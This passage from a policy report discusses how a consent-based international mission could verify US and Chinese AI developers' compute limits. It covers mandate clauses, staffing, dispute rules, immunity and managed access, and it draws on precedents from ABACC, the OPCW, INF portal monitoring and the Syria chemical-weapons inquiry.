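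A consent-based mission could adopt most of these definitions and reporting duties, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are guesses. It could also keep the rule that inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. But other clauses give the inspectors, or the treaty's technical body, power over the developer.

| What the MIRI draft provides | What a consent-based mission could do instead |
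|---|---|
| US and Chinese inspectors must approve each monitored run in writing, and either can refuse | The developer declares the run in advance, and monitors report whether the declaration is complete |
| The technical body can order a pause if a model looks dangerous | Monitors tell the parties what they found, and the developer decides whether to pause |
| Chips must be off if the technical body judges that monitors cannot verify their use, and some hardware may allow remote shutdown | Monitors report that they could not verify the chips' use, and the developer keeps the switch |
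| The technical body must approve transfers of chips and can require states to consolidate them | The developer gives notice of transfers, and each party agrees which sites to declare |
| The head of the technical body can change some limits immediately for 30 days | The head can propose a change, which takes effect once the parties accept it |
| States must ban some AI research, and the technical body interprets the ban | Monitors have no role unless a party makes a specific promise about its research |

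The parties can make strict promises even when monitoring depends on consent. The monitored party could promise to switch off any chips whose use the monitors cannot verify. The monitors would then report whether it had done so, but they could not switch the chips off themselves.

If the mission loses the power to approve training runs, developers can no longer cite its approval when a run later proves dangerous. This advantage is small compared with the loss of protection. The mission can only warn governments about a run, so it is particularly important that developers declare runs in advance.

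### A narrow mandate or a broad one?

Narrow claims are easier to verify and give monitors fewer reasons to ask for secrets. Daley proposes that states declare large training runs without capping them, which is about as narrow as a useful mandate can be. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a small set of claims while withholding model weights, customer data and anything unrelated. Fist and colleagues want governments to target only AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm.

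Scher and colleagues argue that limiting computing power alone would fail, because developers could keep improving AI through better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate, monitors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually even ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Their MIRI draft therefore restricts research too, and relies partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check compliance. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

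A developer can also satisfy the letter of a narrow claim while evading its purpose. It might stop a run just below the limit, call the result a finished model and begin a "new" run from the same weights. A broad ban on anything that "materially advances" dangerous AI would cover this, but monitors would then have to argue with engineers about the purpose of ordinary research. The monitors in Ukraine had a mandate broad enough to cover almost anything but no agreed definition of a violation.

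The narrow side has the better case for a first mission, because a broad mandate is useless if the host state rejects it. A and B could reduce the risk of evasion by combining two or three narrow claims and letting monitors report facts that suggest somebody is avoiding a limit, without declaring a breach. The mission would still be largely unable to detect a sudden improvement in algorithms. Scher and colleagues are right about that weakness, and the parties would have to accept it or promise much more.

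### Duration, renewal and amendment

At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed limit on computing would allow, after three years, a model that would once have needed 27 times as much. That rate is an average and may understate the danger, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

The parties could agree in advance to cut the limit each year to a third of the previous year's level. This would avoid an annual negotiation, but after two years the monitors could tolerate only a ninth as much unexplained chip time. The schedule is therefore realistic only if verification also improves.

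Frequent renewal would keep the mandate current, but each renewal would give a reluctant party another chance to leave or demand concessions. Russia ended the OSCE mission in Ukraine by voting against an extension. A sensible compromise is to agree on access for several years and put the numbers in an annex that the parties review every six months. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites, but missile factories changed far more slowly than AI does.

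Any change to the annex would need the consent of both governments, and of the developer if the change increased the developer's obligations. The parties could treat silence as acceptance after 30 days, so that nobody could block an update by failing to reply. They could also let an expiring mandate continue for 60 days while they negotiated, because even a brief absence can leave a gap in the monitors' records. Officials could start drafting the annex before there is a mission. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

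### A model clause

A clause on training runs might read as follows, with a limit chosen purely for illustration:

The mandate should bar the developer from training any model at the facilities listed in Annex A with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, including all earlier training of that model and of any model from whose weights it began. The limit should apply for two years from the monitors' arrival. Every three months, the developer should give the mission a register of its chips and a record of the jobs they ran, and monitors should be allowed to count the chips and check any job by the methods in Annex B. Monitors should convert unexplained chip time into operations at the rates in Annex B and carry it forward until the developer explains it. The mission should report "limit kept" if the largest declared total plus all unexplained operations is below the limit. It should report "limit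 exceeded" only if direct evidence shows a total above the limit and the developer has had ten days to respond. Otherwise it should report "not determined", with reasons. The mission should make no finding about other sites and give no orders.

Paragraph 1 adds successive runs together, which closes the gap in the MIRI draft's definition. Paragraph 4 prevents a developer from hiding a slow run by leaving a little time unexplained every quarter.

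Suppose the developer's largest declared model used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the monitors cannot explain 10 million chip-hours on H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, those hours could have supplied about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, so the mission reports "limit kept". With 12 million unexplained hours, the total would be about 10.3 × 10²⁵, and the mission would report "not determined" rather than a breach, because the hours might have gone to harmless work.

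The standard of proof is deliberately uneven. Monitors assume the worst about every hour missing from the records when deciding whether to clear the developer, but they need direct evidence to accuse it. A developer could exploit this by keeping poor records so that monitors repeatedly return a finding of "not determined". The parties should therefore agree in advance how many such findings they will tolerate.

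The clause also fails to count an old model's training when a developer trains a new model on the old one's answers instead of starting from its weights. The parties could add the old model's operations to the total, but monitors would then need to know where the training data came from, information that developers guard closely.

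## Who should staff a joint mission, and to whom should it answer?

Even a precise mandate leaves some questions to the monitors' judgement, such as whether a developer has adequately explained a week of missing chip time. An American and a Chinese monitor might disagree honestly, or because their governments want them to. The parties therefore need monitors both sides accept, a rule for settling disagreements, and a way to hold the mission accountable for its mistakes.

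### Three ways to staff a mission

The simplest arrangement is for each party to inspect the other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, watching every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two governments did not have to agree on a joint inspectorate, and each got its information from people it trusted. But nobody else has much reason to believe either team. If American monitors accused a Chinese developer, Beijing could call the accusation propaganda, and other governments would have no independent finding to compare it with.

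An international body could employ the monitors instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks compliance with the global ban on those weapons, has about 100 inspectors who work for it rather than for their home governments. States find it harder to dismiss their findings as partisan. But a new body takes years to build, and somebody has to choose its head. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests growing an International AI Agency out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would at least supply trained people. However, the members he lists are the United States and friendly states, so China would probably see the agency as American.

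Monitors from both parties could also work in mixed teams, perhaps with a few from a neutral state, and write one report. Since everyone would see the same evidence, neither side could easily fabricate or hide it. But a mixed team visiting a Chinese data centre would include Chinese monitors, who could warn the developer what the team was looking for. They would also go home afterwards to a government that cared strongly about the result.

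### What governments have usually chosen

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also studied which kind of inspector governments have written into treaties. In a two-day research sprint run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, they analysed a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties inspecting each other 95% of the time and on an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more than two parties relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

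The likely reason is that two governments can arrange to visit each other, but twenty governments form 190 pairs, and organising visits for each pair would be impractical. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did. By contrast, all ten clauses that barred a state from interfering with the other side's satellites and similar sources were in bilateral treaties.

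These figures record what governments agreed to on paper, and they can't show which inspectors caught more cheating. The gap in remote monitoring may also have more to do with what the treaties cover than with who employed the inspectors, because uranium can be stored under a camera for years.

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and would also go on site when something looked odd or a state asked. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make the accusation. This matters because states have tended not to demand inspections of a suspected violator with a powerful ally.

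They do not address whether such a treaty is politically possible. For a mission between the United States and China alone, their data support mutual inspection, which Washington and Moscow also chose. An automatic trigger could still help two parties, since a request for a visit would cause less offence if both had agreed well in advance on what would trigger it.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

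Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. A Commission with two members from each country governs it, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The agency's Secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and its two most senior officers swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. An Argentine and a Brazilian jointly head each technical section, according to the two governments' memorandum in the United Nations' *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025).

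Each government nominates inspectors, and the Commission appoints them. Argentines then inspect Brazilian facilities and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Almost none of the inspectors do this full-time. They keep their jobs in their countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular visits. In 2024 it called on 55 of its 100 inspectors, who spent an average of about ten days each inside facilities. It carried out 119 inspections in 2025, according to its latest figures.

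Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer who later became ABACC's secretary, described the agency's early years in a talk published as the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*. The agency tried to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who had run or designed the kind of plant being inspected. The accountant focused on the books and measurements, while the plant expert was more likely to notice an undeclared change to the design. An AI mission could similarly pair someone who can audit chip records with someone who has managed large training runs.

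ABACC also withheld information about inspections from its own officers when it had to. Before an unannounced inspection in Brazil, Marzo's Argentine counterpart would tell him only that one was likely within the next four weeks, and he learned nothing more until it was over. At a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base, the operator could delay the inspectors by two hours at most.

An operator once refused to give inspectors some information, and they reported that they couldn't reach any conclusion about the facility. ABACC's secretary faxed the four members of the Commission. One of them told his foreign minister, the minister told the president, and the president ordered the responsible officials to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week, which is impressive. Marzo, who was hardly a neutral judge of the two agencies, thought the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)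 would have needed years to settle the same problem, because its board might not meet for three months.

The two governments had already done much to reconcile by then. They had shown each other their most sensitive enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, before any formal inspections began. As a backstop, the IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions, and it would refer a breach to the UN Security Council, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Marzo added that the nuclear community in both countries was so small that its members would probably notice if colleagues disappeared into a secret programme. He admitted he did not know what would happen if relations went bad.

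The United States and China have none of these advantages, so ABACC's record is weak evidence that mutual inspection could create trust between them. ABACC's structure is still the best available starting point. A joint secretariat with equal numbers from each side would give both governments a stake in the mission. Under cross-inspection, each side's inspectors would visit only the other country's developers. A few neutral staff could handle the scheduling that neither side would want the other to see.

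### Finding monitors whom both sides will accept

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. ABACC paid its officers about twice the local average for similar work, partly to keep them independent. Twice the top OPCW salary would still be only about half of what the lowest-paid of those engineers earns.

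Thirty monitors at $750,000 each would cost $22.5 million a year, which is trivial beside the price of a large data centre. But governments rarely pay officials anything like this, and their other inspectors would notice. The mission also needs real experts, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An OPCW inspector who finds sarin knows what it means, since sarin has no civilian use. The OPCW makes its inspectors leave after seven years and already loses experienced people as a result, so a mission short of experts shouldn't copy that rule.

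Monitors should not work for any AI developer or own shares in one. Borrowing working engineers for ten days a year, as ABACC does, would cost much less, but AI developers compete far more fiercely than Argentine and Brazilian power stations do. A developer would be right to object if a monitor who had just read its training records then went back to work for a rival.

Former employees of AI developers are hard to replace as monitors, because they know where a developer keeps its records and which explanations are nonsense. But they may also have friends or grudges at their old employer. A reasonable rule would bar them from monitoring that employer for two years and let them monitor others. Monitors might also go easy on a developer in the hope of a job there, or leave and sell what they learned. The mission could bar them from working for any developer for six months after they leave, and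 pay them during that time. A longer bar would protect more secrets, but it would deter the best candidates, because a year is a long time to be away from this field.

A monitor on loan from a government has two loyalties. Marzo saw this as a strength, because his inspectors knew that a neighbour's secret weapon would endanger their own country and so took their work seriously. Patriotism can motivate monitors to find a breach, but it can also lead them to see one that isn't there, or to tell their intelligence service at home about everything else in the building. Earlier inspectors in Iraq lost much of their credibility this way. Seconded monitors should serve for at least two years at a time, and the mission itself should pay them and decide their promotions while they serve. The sending governments should promise not to ask them for private reports, though nobody could fully enforce that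 promise.

The host state will also want to vet the monitors and reject some of them. It can't reasonably require them to hold its own security clearance, because the United States would not clear a Chinese official, nor China an American one. But it can check their names against its security services' records. The danger is that a host will reject people because they are good at the job. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, under a safeguards agreement that allowed it to object to individuals.

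ABACC limits the problem by settling objections early. Its Commission approves a list of inspectors, and the Secretariat then chooses from the list without seeking approval for each visit. An AI mission could do the same and limit how many nominees each side may reject without giving reasons. If each side needed 12 monitors and nominated 20, the other side could reject up to five a year, which would leave at least 15. It would have to justify any further objection to both governments, and the mission would record an unjustified one as a refusal of access.

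### When the monitors disagree

Suppose the developer in the earlier example is in state B. Its largest declared model used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, under a limit of 10²⁶. Monitors find that 50,000 H100 chips ran for ten days with no usable job records. Those 12 million chip-hours would be enough to take the model over the limit. The developer says it was using the chips to answer customers' questions and that a software fault destroyed the records. Network meters recorded heavy traffic between the chips, which is typical of training but could have another cause.

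Seven monitors must decide what to report. The three from state A consider the traffic direct evidence of training and favour "limit exceeded". The three from state B accept the developer's explanation and favour "limit kept". The monitor from a neutral state thinks the evidence is insufficient either way and favours "not determined".

If a joint mission can report only by consensus, the monitored party has a veto, which it can use by not attending. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the US-Russian commissions that oversaw the START nuclear treaties, which worked by consensus and in confidence. The commissions resolved disputes under the first treaty, when both governments wanted it to work. But under New START, Russia attended no session between October 2021 and January 2023, when Washington formally accused it of breaking the treaty.

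Majority voting doesn't settle this case either, because the votes split three, three and one. If the neutral monitor adopted A's view, the mission would report a breach by four votes to three, and State B would correctly say that one person had decided the matter. When the two parties have equal numbers of monitors, majority rule means that the neutral monitor decides, so the governments would fight over who appoints that person.

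The mission could instead separate facts from judgments. All seven monitors can sign a statement of how many chips ran, for how long, what the meters showed and which records are missing. Each group then adds its own conclusion with reasons. Both governments receive all the evidence, and A can decide for itself whether to keep meeting its obligations under the agreement.

| Rule | What the mission reports | Who can block a finding | Main weakness |
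|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Nothing | Any monitor | The accused side always has a veto |
| Majority | No majority; "limit exceeded" if the neutral monitor switches to A's side | No single side, if the neutral monitor disagrees with it | One person decides |
| Agreed facts, separate judgments | The evidence, with three conclusions | Nobody, though a side can dispute a fact | Readers may ignore predictable conclusions |

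For two rival powers, reporting agreed facts with separate judgments is the best of these options, mainly because information keeps flowing when the monitors disagree. But if each side's monitors always back their own government, nobody will pay attention to their conclusions. Monitors from B could also refuse to sign an inconvenient fact, so the mission should publish every instrument reading, whether or not they accept it, and require anyone who disputes a reading to explain why.

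If the agreement also attaches consequences to a formal finding, the mission has to produce one. The mission could require five of seven votes for a finding and otherwise report "not determined". A finding against B's developer would then need a vote from at least one monitor from B. Casting that vote would take courage, but it would make the finding very hard to dismiss.

### What the mission answers for

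Monitors need immunity, because a host state that dislikes a finding could otherwise arrest the people who made it. ABACC's permanent officers always have immunity in both Argentina and Brazil, and its part-time inspectors have it while working for the agency.

Immunity shouldn't protect a monitor who copies a model's weights. The usual remedy is a waiver. The 1946 convention on the UN's immunities requires the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and a waiver wouldn't harm the UN's interests. In a joint mission, the head of the mission could hold the power to waive immunity, with an appeal to both governments. The sending government should not hold it, since it may have ordered the theft. Immunity should also cover only official acts. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily leave one of its citizens to the other's courts, so the agreement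 should let the host expel a suspect at once and require the sending state to investigate.

The mission also needs rules for leaks. The OPCW had inspector trainees sign a secrecy agreement along with their letter of appointment. It also has a separate Confidentiality Commission that settles disputes over breaches of secrecy. The commission asked for the Permanent Court of Arbitration to run its registry, because the OPCW's own staff might appear to have a conflict of interest in disputes involving the organisation. An AI developer that suspected a leak would have the same worry about the mission's staff, so it should be able to complain to an outside arbitrator, who could order the mission to remove a monitor or pay compensation.

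Errors and bias are harder to prove. Every three months, a second team that had not visited the site could re-examine a sample of findings using the same records, with the developer's name removed where possible. If monitors from A reported "not determined" for a third of B's data centres but almost none of A's, the reviewers should find out whether B's records were worse. ABACC's Commission set up something similar for enrichment, with specialists from Brazil and Argentina meeting about every six months to discuss inspection methods and criticise the agency's work.

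Whoever funds the mission can weaken it by withholding money. Each government should therefore pay half, a year in advance, so that neither can cut the budget immediately after an unwelcome report. The governments can check how the mission spends the money without interfering with its findings. The rules that the UN General Assembly records for the body preparing the nuclear test-ban treaty are a reasonable model. They provide for independent auditors and yearly accounts that member states formally accept. Developers should provide desks and electricity but pay for nothing else.

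### What the developer and the host state answer for

Monitors can waste weeks at a large company looking for somebody who is allowed to answer a question. The developer should therefore name one senior officer to answer their questions, with the authority to order engineers to produce records and a deputy to cover holidays. This also helps monitors tell honest confusion from obstruction, because they can check whether the officer gave the order.

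The developer should see a draft finding and have ten days to reply. That is long enough to find a missing log, but probably too short to fabricate a convincing one for 50,000 chips. The mission should publish the reply with its finding, even if the monitors think it is wrong. The developer also needs deadlines for fixing problems, perhaps three working days for a broken meter and thirty for a faulty record system, after which monitors would return to check.

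A private developer is not usually a party to an agreement between governments, so the host state must answer for it. ABACC's Commission reports any anomaly to both governments, and the refusal that Marzo described ended only when a president intervened. Presidents are unlikely to want to intervene often, so the host state should make cooperation a legal duty for developers. India did this for chemical inspections, according to guidance from its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Its law sets out the OPCW inspectors' powers and provides for an Indian officer to accompany and observe them.

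The host state also answers for its own conduct, including delayed visas, unexplained rejections of monitors and police searches of laptops. A joint commission with two members from each government, like ABACC's, could meet monthly and give the host 14 days to explain each complaint in writing. It might deadlock over a serious accusation because each side has the same number of votes. But it would leave a dated record of what each government knew, which would make it harder to claim later that nobody had raised the problem.

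### Who may publish, and who may redact

ABACC publishes an annual report with the number of inspections and an overall conclusion, but sends its assessment of each inspection to the national authority concerned. The START commissions kept their proceedings confidential. An AI mission would need to disclose somewhat more, because other developers may be holding back only as long as they believe their rivals are too. But if it published everything, it would reveal the secrets that the developer let it see.

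| Document | Who receives it | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Both governments and the developer | Nobody; the monitors leave out secrets that the finding doesn't need |
| Public summary | Everyone | The developer and the host state, for trade and security secrets only |
| Developer's reply | Attached to both | The mission, if the reply names individuals or reveals someone else's secrets |

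The mission alone should publish the summary, on a date fixed in advance and without waiting for either government's approval. Nobody should be able to redact the finding itself, any dissent, or the fact that something was redacted. OpenAI already lets some assessors disclose how redactions affected their conclusions, and governments should insist on at least the same. If the mission thinks a developer is claiming a trade secret to avoid embarrassment, it could publish with the passage blacked out and ask the outside arbitrator to rule within two weeks.

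### The investigators who blamed Syria

A finding can also end the mission. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. The vote was unanimous, with support from both the United States and Russia, the Syrian government's ally. Another OPCW team, the Fact-Finding Mission, established whether somebody had used a chemical weapon but could not say who, and the Mechanism then investigated who was responsible.

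A three-member panel led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, with a staff chosen for expertise and geographical balance, according to the Mechanism's *Seventh report* (26 October 2017). The Mechanism had no power to compel anyone to give evidence. In the report, it blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack on one village. It also blamed the Syrian government for releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing about 100 people.

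Edmond Mulet, who led the investigators, defended their work at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). They had tested eight explanations for the sarin attack, including that someone had staged it to incriminate the government. A laboratory study matched the sarin to a chemical from Syria's stockpile, and Syria's own information placed its aircraft close to the town at the time. Mulet also said that the investigators had not visited the town because it was too dangerous, and that they could not establish which type of aircraft dropped the bomb or whether it had taken off from the airbase they inspected.

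Russia had already vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the report came out. It wanted to discuss the report before voting, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks* (2017). *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that on 16 November Russia vetoed an American text that had 11 of the Council's 15 votes, while a rival text that Russia backed got only four. Japan then proposed keeping the investigators on for just 30 days. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed that too, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). The mandate expired that night.

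Russia said it would accept an extension only if the investigators first corrected "fundamental flaws" in their methods. It could cite the gaps that Mulet admitted, although they look small beside the rest of the evidence. The UN also circulated Syria's written observations on the report. In 2016 the investigators had also blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks, yet Russia agreed to renew their mandate that November. Naming a culprit did not automatically end the mission, but it gave Syria's powerful ally a reason to end it, which Russia could do when the mandate came up for renewal.

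The finding led to little punishment for Syria, and The Century Foundation (2017) judged at the time that it was unlikely to change the course of the war. But the finding left a public record, which a mission that only counted attacks could not have done.

The Fact-Finding Mission left it to others to name the culprit. An AI mission can't do the same, because when monitors report that the limit was broken in a declared data centre, everyone will know whose data centre it is. Monitors can reduce the risk of being expelled by publishing the agreed facts before any judgment, and the parties can keep the renewal date well away from major reports. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the organisation its own team to identify perpetrators in Syria, and Russia had no veto there. The United States and China would have no larger membership that could overrule either of them, so whichever country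 the mission accused could expel it.

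## What access do monitors need, and how can secrets be protected?

One leaked secret could give the host state a reason to end the mission, so the parties should agree before monitors arrive on how much they may see. The parties also need ways for a developer to answer a monitor's question without revealing other confidential information.

### Levels of access

The kinds of access below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

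| Access | What monitors can find out | What they may also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as test reports | What the developer says it did, and when | Plans and dates, though the developer can edit these first |
| Queries to a model | Whether the released model will do something dangerous | Little that a customer couldn't learn, though many answers together could help train a rival model |
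| Tests on internal versions | What a model can do before release or without its safeguards | How far ahead the developer is |
| Logs and training records | How large a run was, when it happened and on which chips | Training methods, customers and government work |
| Weights and code, under supervision | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and what the code does | The product itself |
| Staff interviews | Why records are missing, and what nobody wrote down | Anything the employee knows |
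| Continuous presence in a data centre | Whether chips move, and what happens between visits | Security routines, shortages and the rhythm of the work |

The order is only approximate, because an hour's interview with an engineer who talks freely may reveal more than a month on site with the chips. More intrusive access also does not always help. For example, monitors checking a limit on training runs could study a model's weights for weeks without establishing how much computing power the training used.

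A model's answers to questions may show that it is dangerous, but not whether the developer tested it before its own staff began using it. To check that, monitors would need dated test records and a way to match them to the right version of the model.

Monitors can sometimes learn what they need from very little data. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

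The mandate could list the steps for checking each claim, starting with the least intrusive. For example, if a developer has promised to test every model before deployment, monitors would first read the test report, then compare the hashes of the tested and deployed weights. They would ask to watch the developer repeat the test only if something didn't match.

### Managed access

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but covers or withholds what they don't need. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which cover inspections that one member state demands at a suspicious site in another. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and property rights. It may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons,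 but may not use that right to hide a violation.

The inspectors must also use the least intrusive methods that will do the job, ignore what is clearly irrelevant, and keep no material that turns out to be unrelated to the suspicion. The treaty lists practical ways to protect secrets, and most have a fairly obvious counterpart at an AI developer.

| At a chemical site | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
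| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Move product plans and customer contracts out of the folders monitors will open |
| Cover displays and equipment | Hide the log columns that name customers or describe a model's design, but show chip numbers, start times and durations |
| Log off computers | Lock engineers' screens and give monitors one terminal with only the agreed records |
| Test samples only for the presence of listed chemicals | Run a search that returns only whether any job exceeded the limit |
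| Let inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random | Let monitors pick jobs or racks at random and examine those fully |
| Admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas | Let one monitor read the training code and tell colleagues only whether it matches the declaration |
| Lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look in from the doorway | Reveal one hidden column for one job, or repeat a short stretch of the job while monitors watch |

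Monitors are more likely to find a large forbidden training run if they sample chip time at random instead of jobs. Suppose a developer lists 2,000 jobs for the month, one of which is a forbidden run. If monitors open 60 jobs at random, they have only a 3% chance of picking it. They could instead pick random hours of chip time and open whichever job was running. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, or 39% of a month's work for a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Five random picks would have about a 91% chance of hitting it. If the developer spread the run over a year, five picks a month would still have an 86% chance of hitting it at least once during the year. The calculation assumes that the list accounts for all the chip time, that the records are genuine and that monitors recognise forbidden training when they see it.

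The most valuable rule requires a state that gives inspectors less than full access to make "every reasonable effort" to settle their concern by other means. For example, a developer that won't show monitors its training code might offer power and network records for the hours when the code was running. The developer should propose the alternative, since it knows what records it has, but the monitors should judge whether it is good enough. If it isn't, they report "not determined".

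States have rehearsed challenge inspections under these rules, but none requested a real one in the treaty's first 25 years. Chemical inspectors also look for physical evidence, so a site can cover its computers without hiding a tank of nerve agent. At an AI developer, the evidence of a breach may be in the records that the developer most wants to cover.

### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

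*Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention has had no formal means of monitoring compliance since it entered into force in 1975. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add one. Under it, states would have declared relevant facilities, including private ones, and accepted visits to clear up questions about the declarations.

American drug companies objected strongly to the visits. The heads of three trade associations called them "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger companies' research, according to *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021). Seachrist, a journalist who covered the biotechnology industry, reported that companies also worried a visit would bring them the same bad press as an accusation. Companies had already had one bad experience in 1994, when the State Department arranged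 for a Russian team to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana and handled the visit poorly.

The draft did let states take whatever measures they thought necessary to protect confidentiality, but they had to make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions in other ways. This rule was almost the same as the chemical weapons formula. In 2000 the industry's main trade association and the Federation of American Scientists published a joint paper on the draft (available from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016).

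The US government tried out managed access at one of its own facilities. Brown, a Commerce Department official who opposed the protocol, reports that the visitors still picked up some proprietary information and became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though their hosts had offered alternatives. Brown also reports that it was "almost impossible" to demonstrate that nobody was doing illicit work there. One trial at one site can't settle whether managed access works, but it shows that the approach can leak secrets and still fail to reassure visitors.

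Brown blames the approach that the negotiators copied from nuclear and chemical inspections, which largely count critical materials. The bacterium *E. coli* can replicate every 15 minutes, so counting it proves very little. Monitors on an AI mission could count chips much as inspectors count fuel rods, but counting copies of a model's weights would prove very little, because anyone can copy them faster than bacteria divide.

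On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would not improve verification and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records him denying that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. His denial is partly convincing, because the Pentagon and the CIA had their own secret biodefence research to protect. But the companies' demands had helped to weaken the inspections, and that weakness gave officials another reason to reject them, so the treaty still has no inspectors.

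AI negotiators could make the same mistake if they wrote the access rules before consulting developers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug industry to plan trial inspections. It noted that American chemical companies had helped write the procedures for the chemical weapons treaty. Governments could likewise ask several AI developers to host trial inspections. After each one, the monitors would list every secret they thought they had learned, and the developer would tighten the rules wherever the list was accurate.

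### Watching the gate at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) let American and Soviet inspectors stationed at each other's missile plants watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but did not let them inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have the Soviets open its canister.

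At Magna, Utah, Soviet inspectors monitored a Hercules Corporation factory that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The factory was still making other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US government and the company put a two-mile double fence around the site and built a single exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. The inspectors, who had American escorts, could examine those vehicles. Hercules trained all its employees in security before the inspectors arrived.

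The arrangement nearly broke down over CargoScan. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised questions about X-ray safety, the storage of magnetic tapes and joint procedures, and did not accept that the machine was ready. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Americans asked to scan it. The railcar sat under American guard for eight days while the two governments argued. The Soviets then announced that it was leaving. They agreed to open the missile's canister, but sent out two more railcars the same day without a scan, despite American objections.

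US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, changed some procedures to meet the Soviet concerns, and had the machine running by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments had signed a detailed agreement on portal procedures only the previous December, a year and a half after the treaty took effect. The monitoring survived the dispute and ended on 31 May 2001, when the agreed 13 years were up, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. AI negotiators should expect similar arguments about every meter and test the equipment before the mission depends on it.

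### Where is the gate in a data centre?

A guard at the door of a data centre could help keep the register accurate by checking that nobody carried chips in or out, but would not see a model being sent out over a cable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It could be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, or carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

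A developer could cap the rate at which data leaves its network. At 10 megabytes a second, it could still send customers more than a million words a second, but sending out a terabyte of model weights would take over a day. Someone who hid the weights among the answers, using 1% of the traffic, would need nearly four months. Monitors could check how much data was leaving without reading the customers' answers. They could also check the hash of any model the developer declared it was sending out, to confirm that it had passed the agreed tests.

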